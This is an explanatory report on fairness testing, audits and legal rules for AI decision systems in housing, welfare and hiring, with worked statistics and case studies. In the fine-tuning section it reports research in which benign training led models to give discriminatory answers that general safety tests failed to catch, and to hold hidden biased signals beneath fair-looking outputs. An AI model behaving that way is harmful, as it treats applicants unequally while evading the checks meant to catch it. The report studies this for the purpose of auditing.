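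All six tasks used tables of facts, such as age and number of previous offences. The comparison didn't test a language model's main advantage, which is that it can process letters and notes. An office whose files contain only such facts has little reason to fine-tune a language model, but an office that receives letters might have one.

### Why small groups can get a worse fit

Training usually reduces the average error over all the examples, so large groups count for more. Suppose men make up 80% of the files, and a possible adjustment to the model would lower the average error for men by 1 point but raise it for women by 3 points. The overall change is

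0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2.

The training program would make this adjustment because the total error falls, even though women lose three times as much as men gain.

Cheaper training methods can make this worse by leaving less room to fit both groups. The most common one, *low-rank adaptation* or LoRA, leaves each large table of numbers W₀ in the model unchanged and adds a small correction:

**W = W₀ + B × A**

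If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, then B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is the *rank*. With a rank of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, found that lower ranks often widened accuracy gaps between groups. When GPT-2 classified the sentiment of sentences, the gap was 17.4 points at rank 2 and 8.8 points after full fine-tuning. For OPT 1.3B, the gaps were 6.9 and 7.4 points, so rank made little difference. Both models are small and old, and classifying sentiment is very different from deciding who gets rent assistance.

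### A housing audit with about 70 test cases

The closest study to the housing office's situation is *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026). It used records on 471 clients of a non-profit that works with homeless people on the street to predict the best housing each client would reach by 2021. There were four levels: still on the street; another temporary place, such as a hospital; a shelter or transitional housing; and permanent supportive housing.

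The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on 75% of the clients and kept 15% for the final test. Some versions also received a language model's summary of outreach workers' notes about the client. For comparison, they trained a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees.

Among people who reached a given housing level, the true positive rate is the share the model predicted would reach it. Lee and colleagues compared the rates for each racial group, and for men and women, with the rate for all clients. The table gives the largest of these differences.

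| Model | Accuracy | Largest gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70B model, no fine-tuning | 23% | 11 points |
| 70B model, fine-tuned | 70% | 21 points |
| Fine-tuned, with casenote summaries | 69% | 10 points |
| Fine-tuned, with summaries and a hint about past housing | 69% | 47 points |
| Random forest | 61% | 17 points |

Lee and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made the model more accurate but less fair, probably because the data had about four men for every woman. They also conclude that the summaries reduced the gaps. The hint in the fourth row pointed the model to the best housing a client had reached before 2019, which was the single most useful fact for the random forest. The researchers suggest that the hint reintroduced past inequalities in access to housing.

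These explanations are plausible, but the test set is too small to confirm them. It contained about 70 people, so the margin of error for an accuracy of 70% is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 70) ≈ 0.11, or 11 points.

The rise from 23% to 70% is far too large to be chance. The difference between 70% and 69% is about one person.

The gaps are much less certain. With four men for every woman, the test set would have about 14 women, spread over four housing levels. If 18 people reached one level, 4 of them women, then changing the model's prediction for one of those women would move the women's rate by 25 points and the overall rate by about 6, so the gap would move by about 19. That is more than the 11-point drop, from 21 to 10, that Lee and colleagues credit to the summaries. Two changed predictions would be enough to raise the gap from 10 to 47 points.

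Even if the model's true positive rate were 70% for both men and women, the women's measured rate in this example would typically differ from the overall rate by about 20 points by chance. Taking the largest of many such differences makes the figure even larger, as with the six dice in the agent tests.

The small gap before fine-tuning is misleading too. The original model tended to predict shelter or transitional housing. If it had predicted that for everyone, its true positive rate would have been 100% at that level and 0% at the other three for every group, so the gap would have been zero. Once a model starts to distinguish between people, it can make different mistakes about different groups.

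Women had lower true positive rates than men in most versions of the model, which fits the explanation about group size. But all the versions were tested on data from the same few women. Measuring the women's rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 320 women at each level, or roughly 6,500 clients in total if the share of women stayed the same and clients were spread evenly over the levels. Lee and colleagues judge that an agency can safely add casenote summaries, but a test of this size can't establish that. The records also show who got housing, not who needed it most, so they may reflect discrimination by landlords.

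### When harmless training weakens fair behaviour

Fine-tuning can change how a model treats groups of people even when the training data isn't about those groups. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on ordinary conversations, using several methods that need little compute, and analysed 235 of the resulting versions. They asked the models questions about short scenarios. In one, a boy and a girl stayed behind to talk to the teacher, and the model had to say which of them was bad at maths. The right answer is "unknown" if the text doesn't reveal this.

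Fairness got worse overall after fine-tuning. On questions with too little information, a quarter of the fine-tuned versions lost at least 13 percentage points of accuracy. The declines were largest for questions about sexual orientation and nationality, and the categories that had started out fairest tended to get worse the most. Another 96 versions, trained on programming exercises, also became less accurate on these questions.

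LoRA and a similar method did less damage than training methods that learn an invisible addition to the prompt. This fits Das and colleagues' finding that when they used LoRA to remove toxic language, low ranks kept more of the original model's toxic answers. A small correction preserves more of the original behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was fair. The quiz questions measure stereotypes rather than decisions, though, so we can't tell from a drop in accuracy how many applicants a model would treat differently.

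In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a much larger effect. They fine-tuned four small models on 1,000 examples about farming and animal breeding, where choosing animals by sex is normal. Then they asked the models about equality between men and women, for instance at work. Another language model, acting as judge, rated 0.6% to 3.4% of the answers unacceptable before the training and 29% to 51% afterwards.

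Three general safety tests would not have revealed this, since no more than 3.3% of answers failed in any of them after the same training. The researchers had written the questions to resemble the training examples, so ordinary fine-tuning would probably do less harm. But a housing office could have a similar problem if it trained its model on placements in a women's refuge, where sex is a legitimate criterion. It should check that the model doesn't start using sex in rent cases.

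A model can also pass a test that changes only the applicant's name and still have the underlying bias. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) is a preliminary draft by two Bank of England researchers, writing in a personal capacity, about mortgage decisions. It reports that a model can make equal decisions while still containing racial signals, and that slight further training can make the decisions unequal.

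### Remedies during and after training

To address a shortage of women in the data, Lee and colleagues created artificial records until there were about 70% as many women as men. They found no consistent improvement, though their test could have missed a moderate one.

Li and colleagues had more success with methods that weaken the link between group and outcome in the training data. On average, these reduced the gaps by about 40% and accuracy by about 2%. In the COMPAS task, a method called correlation tuning cut the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini's racial gap from 62 points to 5, with almost no loss in predictive performance.

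However, narrowing the gap can make a model much less accurate, so the gap alone is a poor basis for choosing a model. In the income task, another method reduced GPT-4o mini's gap in selection rates between men and women from 17 percentage points to 2. But the average of its accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else fell from 79% to 57%, when guessing would give 50%.

Bakman and colleagues mixed up to 4,000 general safety examples into training that had made models careless about privacy, and the problem remained. Examples from the specific area where the models had gone wrong worked much better, but a developer must first know which area that is.

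Another approach leaves the model alone and changes how its answers count. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, trained a small second model to score each step of a written chain of reasoning for fairness. For training, they used 255,000 reasoning steps that GPT-4o mini had labelled as biased or unbiased. When a decision is needed, the main model produces 32 chains of reasoning, each with an answer. The answers then vote, with weights that depend on the chain's average fairness score s:

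**weight ∝ exp(s / τ)**

The setting τ determines how much a chain's fairness score affects the weight of its vote. In one COMPAS case, a chain that cited the defendant's race as a risk factor scored 0.70, and one that treated race as neutral scored 0.93. With τ = 0.2, the second chain's vote counts exp(0.23 / 0.2) ≈ 3.2 times as much as the first's.

Fine-tuning reduced the gap between Black and white defendants in false predictions of reoffending by 25% to 75%, without lowering accuracy. Gaps also shrank when the model moderated online comments and guessed people's occupations from biographies. Counting the differences in both error rates together, the largest gap was between comments that mentioned Christians and comments that mentioned Muslims. It started above 60 points and fell by more than 10. With a different main model, the gap in true positive rates on COMPAS, the defendant data,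 was wider than under a simple majority vote, although the combined gap was smaller.

The labels were also rough. GPT-4o mini agreed with human annotators on 75% of a small sample, while the humans agreed with each other on 88%. The method's main limitation is that it can only penalise bias that appears in the written reasoning. Claude 4 Sonnet never mentioned race or sex in the résumé decisions that Karvonen and Marks examined. The models that Lee and colleagues asked for reasons did not mention them either, so the fairness model would have had nothing to penalise in either case.

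### What to test again after a change

An office should repeat the name test and its group comparisons whenever it changes the training data, training method, prompt or model. Even one added hint might change the results, as in the housing audit, and replacing the original model could change them more than anything in the office's own records.

The most useful preparation is to set aside a fixed collection of carefully checked past cases that the office never uses for training, with the natural mix of applicants and enough people from the smaller groups. The office can then run the old and new models on the same cases and compare their decisions within each group. Suppose the new model refuses 40 qualified tenants from group B whom the old one approved, and approves 20 whom the old one refused. The test used earlier for pairs of names gives

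(|40 − 20| − 1)² / (40 + 20) ≈ 6.0,

which is above the 3.84 needed for significance. The new model is therefore probably worse for qualified tenants in B, and the office should make the same comparison for A to see whether only one group lost out.

The threshold needs checking too. If fine-tuning shifts the scores, people who used to pass a threshold of 70 may now be refused, even if the model ranks everyone in the same order as before. An office that rents its model from another company needs advance notice of updates so that it knows when to run these tests.

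## Audits of real decisions

A housing office that has tested its system on prepared files still has to check its real decisions. An audit of those decisions covers everything that contributed to them, including failed searches, caseworkers and appeals. But real applicants differ in more than their names, unlike the copies in a matched-application test, so an auditor who finds a gap between groups has to work out what caused it.

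### Choosing whom to count

The auditor first chooses a period, a kind of decision and a list of people. The safest list contains everyone who applied, because some applicants drop out at every later stage. In the rent example, the office ended up approving 620 of group A's 1,000 applicants and 395 of group B's, an impact ratio of 0.64. Suppose 100 of B's unsuccessful applicants had given up when the agent asked for more documents. If the office left them out as "incomplete", B's selection rate would rise from 39.5% to 43.9% and the ratio to 0.71, although no more applicants had been approved.

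Combining different kinds of decisions can create a gap between groups that exists in none of them. Suppose a city approves 80% of applications for one benefit and 20% for another, regardless of the applicant's group. If 800 of group A's 1,000 applicants want the first benefit and 800 of group B's 1,000 want the second, the city approves 68% of A and 32% of B. An auditor should therefore compare the groups within each kind of decision as well as overall. The overall gap may still matter, for instance if officials steer B's members towards the benefit that is harder to get.

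### The four-fifths rule and chance

Under a long-standing rule of thumb for hiring, American regulators generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). The rule is not the legal test for discrimination, and it doesn't account for how many people applied, which can make it misleading for both small and large employers.

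| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 20 of 50 (40%) | 2,000 of 5,000 (40%) |
| Selected from group B | 15 of 50 (30%) | 1,700 of 5,000 (34%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Four-fifths rule | Fails | Passes |
| z | 1.05 | 6.2 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.44 to 1.29 | 0.81 to 0.89 |

The z in the table compares the gap with the size of gap that luck usually produces:

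**z = (rate A − rate B) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/nA + 1/nB))**

Here p is the overall selection rate, and nA and nB are the numbers of applicants in groups A and B. For the small employer, this gives 0.10 / √(0.35 × 0.65 × 0.04) ≈ 1.05. A value above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level.

The small employer fails the rule, but a gap this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time. Selecting one more person from group B would have raised the ratio to 0.8. The large employer passes, but its gap would arise by chance less than once in a billion tries. If it had selected group B applicants at group A's rate, it would have selected 300 more of them.

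An even-handed employer with 50 applicants from each of two groups and a 35% selection rate would fail the four-fifths rule by chance about 40% of the time. Comparing more groups makes failure more likely. With seven groups of 50, the lowest selection rate would typically be about 0.6 of the highest.

A significance test has the opposite weakness, because with enough applicants even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. Auditors should therefore report the ratio with its confidence interval, which shows how large the gap is and how uncertain the estimate is.

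The same formula works for error rates if the auditor counts only the relevant people. In the rent example, the final gap of five points in true positive rates (540 of 600 against 255 of 300) gives a z of 2.2, so luck is an unlikely explanation. With a quarter as many cases, z would be about 1.1 and the auditor couldn't rule out luck.

The gap in the office's selection rates has a z-score of about 10, but much of the gap comes from the difference in base rates, which a significance test doesn't adjust for.

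### When the group is unknown

Many organisations don't ask applicants for their race, and many applicants decline to give it. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 audits of hiring software that employers and vendors published under a New York City law. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most of them.

They calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group. If that group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants are unidentified, its true selection rate lies between

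**s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).**

Suppose an employer selected 500 of 1,000 applicants known to be in group A and 90 of 200 known to be in group B, an impact ratio of 0.90. If another 100 applicants were unidentified and all belonged to B, B's selection rate could be anywhere from 30% to 63%, and the impact ratio from 0.60 to 1.27. On the same assumption, 70% of the ratios in the published audits that gave the number of unidentified applicants could have been below 0.8.

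Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a worst case. When they assumed instead that the unidentified applicants were spread across groups in the same way as the identified ones, the figure fell to 28%. An employer can also narrow the range because it knows how many of the unidentified applicants it selected. If it selected 40 of the 100 in this example, the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.60 to 0.67.

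Another option is to estimate each person's group from their surname and address. The usual American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two census figures:

**P(group given surname and area) ∝ P(group given surname) × P(area given group)**

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40% to group B, and that 2 in every 10,000 members of A and 6 in every 10,000 members of B live in a certain neighbourhood. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for A and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for B. A person with that surname in that neighbourhood therefore has a 2.4 / (1.2 + 2.4) = 67% chance of belonging to B. The calculation assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

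These estimates can distort a gap in either direction. Suppose a city's north and south districts have equal numbers of applicants. Group A makes up 80% of applicants in the north and 20% in the south, and the rest belong to group B. An auditor who knows only where each applicant lives can count each northerner as 0.8 of a person in A and 0.2 in B, or put every northerner in A.

| What the office does | True approval rates (A, B) | Counting people as fractions | Using the likelier group |
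|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 60% of A and 40% of B in both districts | 60%, 40% | 54%, 46% | 56%, 44% |
| Approves 60% of northerners and 40% of southerners, whatever their group | 56%, 44% | 56%, 44% | 60%, 40% |

In the first row, both methods hide much of the gap, because each estimated group contains many people from the other group. The true impact ratio is 0.67, but counting people as fractions gives 0.87, which would pass the four-fifths rule. In the second row, counting people as fractions measures the gap exactly, while assigning each person to the likelier group exaggerates it. An auditor can't tell which row applies without knowing why the office refused people, which is usually what the audit is meant to find out.

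Using surnames makes the estimates more accurate but doesn't remove the problem. It would be safer to invite a random sample of applicants to report their group voluntarily, separately from the application, and check the estimates against their answers.

### When nobody learns whether a refusal was wrong

In fraud detection, investigators learn the truth only about the people they investigate. Because of this problem, called selective labels, an office that checks tenants' circumstances only after paying them can calculate its precision but not its true or false positive rate.

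The office could ask experienced staff to re-examine a random sample of refusals. In the rent example, 380 people in A ended up without help, including 60 who qualified, as did 605 people in B, including 45 who qualified. If staff re-examined 100 refusals from each group, they would find about 16 qualified people in A and 7 in B. Scaling these up gives a true positive rate of roughly 86% to 94% for A and 78% to 95% for B. These ranges overlap so much that the office couldn't confirm the real gap of five points without re-examining most of the refusals. Staff who share the original caseworkers' assumptions would also repeat some of their mistakes.

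Comparing caseworkers can also help estimate how many qualified people were refused, provided the office assigns files at random. Suppose two caseworkers each get 200 files from group B. The stricter one approves 70, of whom 60 turn out to qualify, and the more lenient one approves 90, of whom 72 qualify. Random assignment should make the two sets of files similar, so the stricter caseworker probably refused about 12 qualified people whom the other would have approved. Apart from chance differences between the sets, the stricter caseworker's true positive rate is therefore at most about 83% (60 of 72). It could be lower, because the comparison doesn't count qualified people whom both would refuse.

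The most direct remedy is to approve a small random share of the people the system would refuse and see how many qualify. A lender that does this will make some bad loans. The equivalent in fraud work is to investigate some people at random, which burdens people who have given no cause for suspicion.

### Anterior's audit of its own software

In the Anterior audit, Selvaraj and colleagues avoided the problem of selective labels by using only cases that nurses had also reviewed. There were 7,166 of these cases, under 27 medical guidelines. In the table, an error is any disagreement with the nurse, and differences are in percentage points.

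| Groups compared | Cases with known group | Error rates | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.7 to +0.7 |
| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | 6,786 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.7 to +0.7 |
| Lower and higher income, judged by type of insurance | 1,929 | 5.9%, 5.7% | −2.6 to +2.8 |
| Non-white and white | 920 | 6.7%, 7.3% | −4.8 to +3.7 |

All four intervals lie inside the company's tolerance of five points either way. But some guidelines are harder to apply than others, and groups need different treatments, so Selvaraj and colleagues also compared patients under the same guideline with a regression:

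**error ~ group + guideline + other characteristics**

The results for sex, age and income hardly changed. For race, the intervals now extended just beyond five points, for example from −4.7 to +5.5. The patient's race was missing from 87% of the files, and only 164 patients were recorded as non-white, so that group's error rate was based on about 11 errors. The test had only a 51% chance of detecting a real gap of five points. Selvaraj and colleagues rightly call the result for race inconclusive.

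A five-point tolerance is also generous when the overall error rate is 6%, since one group's rate could be nearly double another's. The intervals for sex and age exclude gaps close to five points, but those for income and race don't exclude gaps of two or three.

A bigger weakness is that the comparison combines errors with opposite effects on patients. The software wrongly approved 230 requests and needlessly sent 203 to a person for review. A wrong approval gets the patient the treatment, while a needless review delays it. If one group had most of the wrong approvals and another had most of the needless reviews, their error rates could still be equal. The company could easily show whether this happened by publishing the two kinds of error separately for each group.

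Anterior also had a stake in the result, and it chose the tolerance, the data and the standard for a correct decision. The nurses reviewed each case after the software had, so any who saw its recommendation may have leaned towards agreeing with it. An outside auditor could give a sample of the same files to other clinicians without showing them the software's recommendations.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

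Amsterdam worked harder on fairness than most cities, and its system still failed in use. Guo, Geiger and Braun described the case in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city wanted software called Smart Check to flag welfare applications that needed a closer check for errors or fraud. Applicants don't want to be flagged, so the main question was how often the software wrongly flagged people in each group.

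The developers trained a fairly simple statistical model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant but not nationality, sex or age. The model still wrongly flagged people with a non-Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. The developers then changed how much weight each training case carried, which narrowed the gap in their tests.

In 2023 the city tested the corrected model on new applications for three months. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women more often than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, but was not clearly better at finding the applications that needed attention. The city dropped the project that November.

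The investigation did not establish why the bias changed. Selective labels may be part of the explanation. The people a city has investigated may differ from the people who apply, so weights that balance the errors among those investigated may unbalance them among applicants. A short pilot also produces few wrong flags per group, so some of the change could be chance. Either way, the pilot was worth running because the city found the problem before using the software on all its applicants and was willing to stop.

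### New York City's published impact ratios

New York City has tried to make such checks routine. Under Local Law 144, which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

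The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. Because the law covers only sex and race, *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the audits as studies of disparate impact, not of bias in general.

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the 116 audits. In an earlier study they cite, 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. Part of the difference arises because each audit contains many ratios. If 4% of ratios are low and an audit contains 15 independent ones, the chance of at least one low ratio is 1 − 0.96¹⁵, or about 46%. Chance will also produce some low ratios in small groups. All the low ratios came from comparisons that involved race, and none from comparisons of sex alone.

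For tools that give scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scores above the median, regardless of the score the employer requires, so the audit can miss a gap in who is selected. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of these are men, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 5 / 15, or 0.33.

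An audit may not reflect the decisions of the employer that publishes it, because the law lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. If one employer selects 50% of white and 30% of Black applicants, and another of the same size does the reverse, both can publish a ratio of 1. Gerchick and colleagues found that several employers' audits of HireVue's software seemed to contain results from the same analyses.

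An auditor may use test data when there is too little real data, and 16% of audit reports did so. In one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the scores contained no information about the tool.

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. The rest aren't necessarily breaking New York City's AI hiring law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that an employer can therefore avoid the audit by giving human managers the predominant role. The recruiters who approved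 an AI agent's candidates with little scrutiny still felt in full control, which suggests that this role is hard to verify.

### What the state comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". The city had relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its 311 helpline never reached the right agency, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out audits under the law, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one test caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

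DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditors' independence and the data they used. Nobody has fully investigated these potential violations, and DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

The agency accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to find out why it received so few. Most applicants have no way of knowing that software rejected them, so the agency would probably receive few complaints even if violations were common.

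The agency has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a division for research and data analysis, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing from the law firm WilmerHale. Automated decisions are among the agency's priorities, and the firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. A more active agency could catch employers that publish no audit or a bad one. It still couldn't use this law to penalise an employer for a low ratio, because the law only requires the employer to measure and publish it.

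### Federal policy since April 2025

An employer with a low ratio might still face a claim under federal civil rights law, though the government is now less likely to bring one. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give less priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). These rules concern practices that exclude one group more than others without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended it.

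Agencies followed the order. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workplace discrimination complaints, would close its pending disparate-impact cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

The order did not repeal any statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination law in 1991, so workers themselves can still sue employers. But they will often have to sue without a federal investigator who can demand the employer's records, which an outsider needs to calculate an impact ratio.

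Some states have moved in the other direction. Mills reports that since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut haven't been able to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing out that they used automated software. The state's human rights commission may consider an employer's bias testing, but the testing doesn't guarantee protection.

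### Mobley v. Workday

In a closely watched private lawsuit against Workday, Derek Mobley says that employers using the company's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and he blames its screening features. More than 11,500 organisations use the software. In May 2025 a federal court in California provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective claim of age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge also let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

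The plaintiffs now want the court to recognise nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked the court to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings, which largely concern the same difficulties that arise in any audit of real decisions.

It is hard to decide whom to count in the collective, which is for people whom Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened". Workday argues that there is no evidence this happened to most of those who joined. Each employer chooses whether to turn the features on and how to configure them. Among the employers in the applications the plaintiffs described, 112 had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not. Workday says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from both groups.

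Most applicants for most jobs get rejected, so rejections from both kinds of employer show little about whether the software changed anyone's chances. A useful comparison would need selection rates by age for similar jobs with and without the features.

Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the records the company handed over don't include ages, and gave no opinion on whether the software caused the rejections. An auditor might estimate age from graduation dates or career length, but those estimates would contain errors similar to those in estimates of race from surnames and addresses.

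Workday also says it "made none of the decisions" and that recruiters at each employer chose whom to reject. If the court accepts this, applicants might have to sue hundreds of employers separately, each with too few rejections to distinguish a real gap from chance. The filings contain only one side's arguments, and the court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. The hearing on both motions is set for 9 March 2027.

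## Laws and provider policies that require human review

New York's hiring law requires employers to compare groups, while several broader laws rely on human review of individual decisions. If the rent-assistance office gave a tenant a score of 65 and a caseworker refused her application, her rights would depend on where she lives.

| Law | What triggers it | When a person steps in | What she can do if that fails |
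|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | A decision with serious effects that software makes alone | After the decision, if she asks | Complain to the regulator or sue |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Use of a "high-risk" system | While the system runs, but not necessarily in her case | Ask for an explanation, complain to a regulator |
| UK data protection law | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | After the decision, if she asks | Complain to the regulator or sue |
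| Colorado, from January 2027 | A refusal that software materially influenced | After the decision, if she asks | Report it to the attorney general |
| California, from January 2027 | A large business replaces human decision-making with software | She opts out beforehand or appeals afterwards | Complain to the state |

The office already sends recommended refusals to a caseworker. This review can leave the tenant with fewer rights under the GDPR and the British and Californian rules, because their provisions on automated decisions stop applying once a person is meaningfully involved in the decision.

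### Europe's rule on decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

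Under the European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, the office can't avoid Article 22 by having a caseworker give the decision a token check. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

A high rate of agreement with the model doesn't by itself prove that human review was a token check. In the rent example, caseworkers reversed 75 of the 1,060 refusals the model recommended, so they agreed with it 93% of the time. But 880 of the 1,060 recommendations were correct, so even a perfect caseworker would have agreed 83% of the time. A court would also need to know what the caseworkers read and how long they spent on each file.

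In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for two organisations to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between them. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. Workday says much the same about the employers that use its software. The Court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal.

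If a city bought tenant scores from a company and the city's caseworkers nearly always followed them, the company could therefore be the one making the automated decision. The Court did not specify what percentage of the scores the caseworkers would have to follow.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The housing office would have to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

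These duties don't entitle the tenant to have someone re-examine her file. The Act requires people to check individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two people must generally confirm a match. But Article 86 gives her a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which could help her appeal under other laws.

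The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems like the housing office's and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk category, so it may be of little use until those duties start.

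Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, identify three ways human oversight could make AI decisions fairer. A person can correct biased output, take responsibility for the result, and consider circumstances that the software does not account for. They conclude that the AI Act only partly supports these aims. For example, it does not specify how an organisation should structure its oversight or how long it should last, and the explanations it requires may lead overseers to trust the system too much.

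### Britain's looser rule and stricter guidance

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone. Organisations must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if the person asks. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. All the Act's changes to data protection law are now in force, according to *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the ICO, the British data protection regulator.

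The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and the regulator's toolkit suggests how an auditor could check for that involvement. Under the toolkit, organisations should log every override with the reason for it, give reviewers a manageable caseload, and make sure reviewers are independent and can influence senior managers. They should also document how reviewers will test the system for accuracy and bias. An optional check is a "mystery shopping" exercise that uses deliberately misleading information.

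These are a regulator's expectations, so a tenant couldn't win a case just by showing that the office kept no log. But without a log, the office would find it harder to show that caseworkers ever disagreed with the model.

### Colorado replaces a duty of care

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI in important decisions. It required developers and the organisations that use their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Organisations using the systems also had to run risk-management programmes and assess the systems' impact.

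None of this took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and a federal court paused enforcement on 27 April, according to the National Law Review. On 14 May, weeks before the original law's start date, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It removed the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

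The new Act applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. An organisation must give notice that it uses the software and, within 30 days of a refusal, explain the software's role in plain language. The person can correct false data and ask for "meaningful human review", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines the reviewer as someone who

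- has authority to approve, change or override the decision
- considers the relevant primary evidence available
- has training for the review
- "does not default to the system output"
- has enough information to understand the system's purpose, limitations and inputs, and the main factors behind its output.

The tenant could ask for a review even though a caseworker had already seen her file, because the software only has to have "materially influenced" the refusal. Under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the new reviewer should, whenever feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. The organisation would have 45 days to respond and would have to suspend the refusal in the meantime "where possible". Suspension could keep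 someone in a flat while a landlord reconsiders ending the lease, but it wouldn't provide rent money to someone who had been refused it.

Two examples in the draft show how much a review could vary. In the first, a landlord's software recommends against renewing a lease because of past violations, but its data do not show that investigators had cleared the tenant of some of them. Checking the software would not help, so the reviewer must consider the tenant's new evidence. Because housing is a basic need, the landlord would have to review the case unless it could prove that a review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the result.

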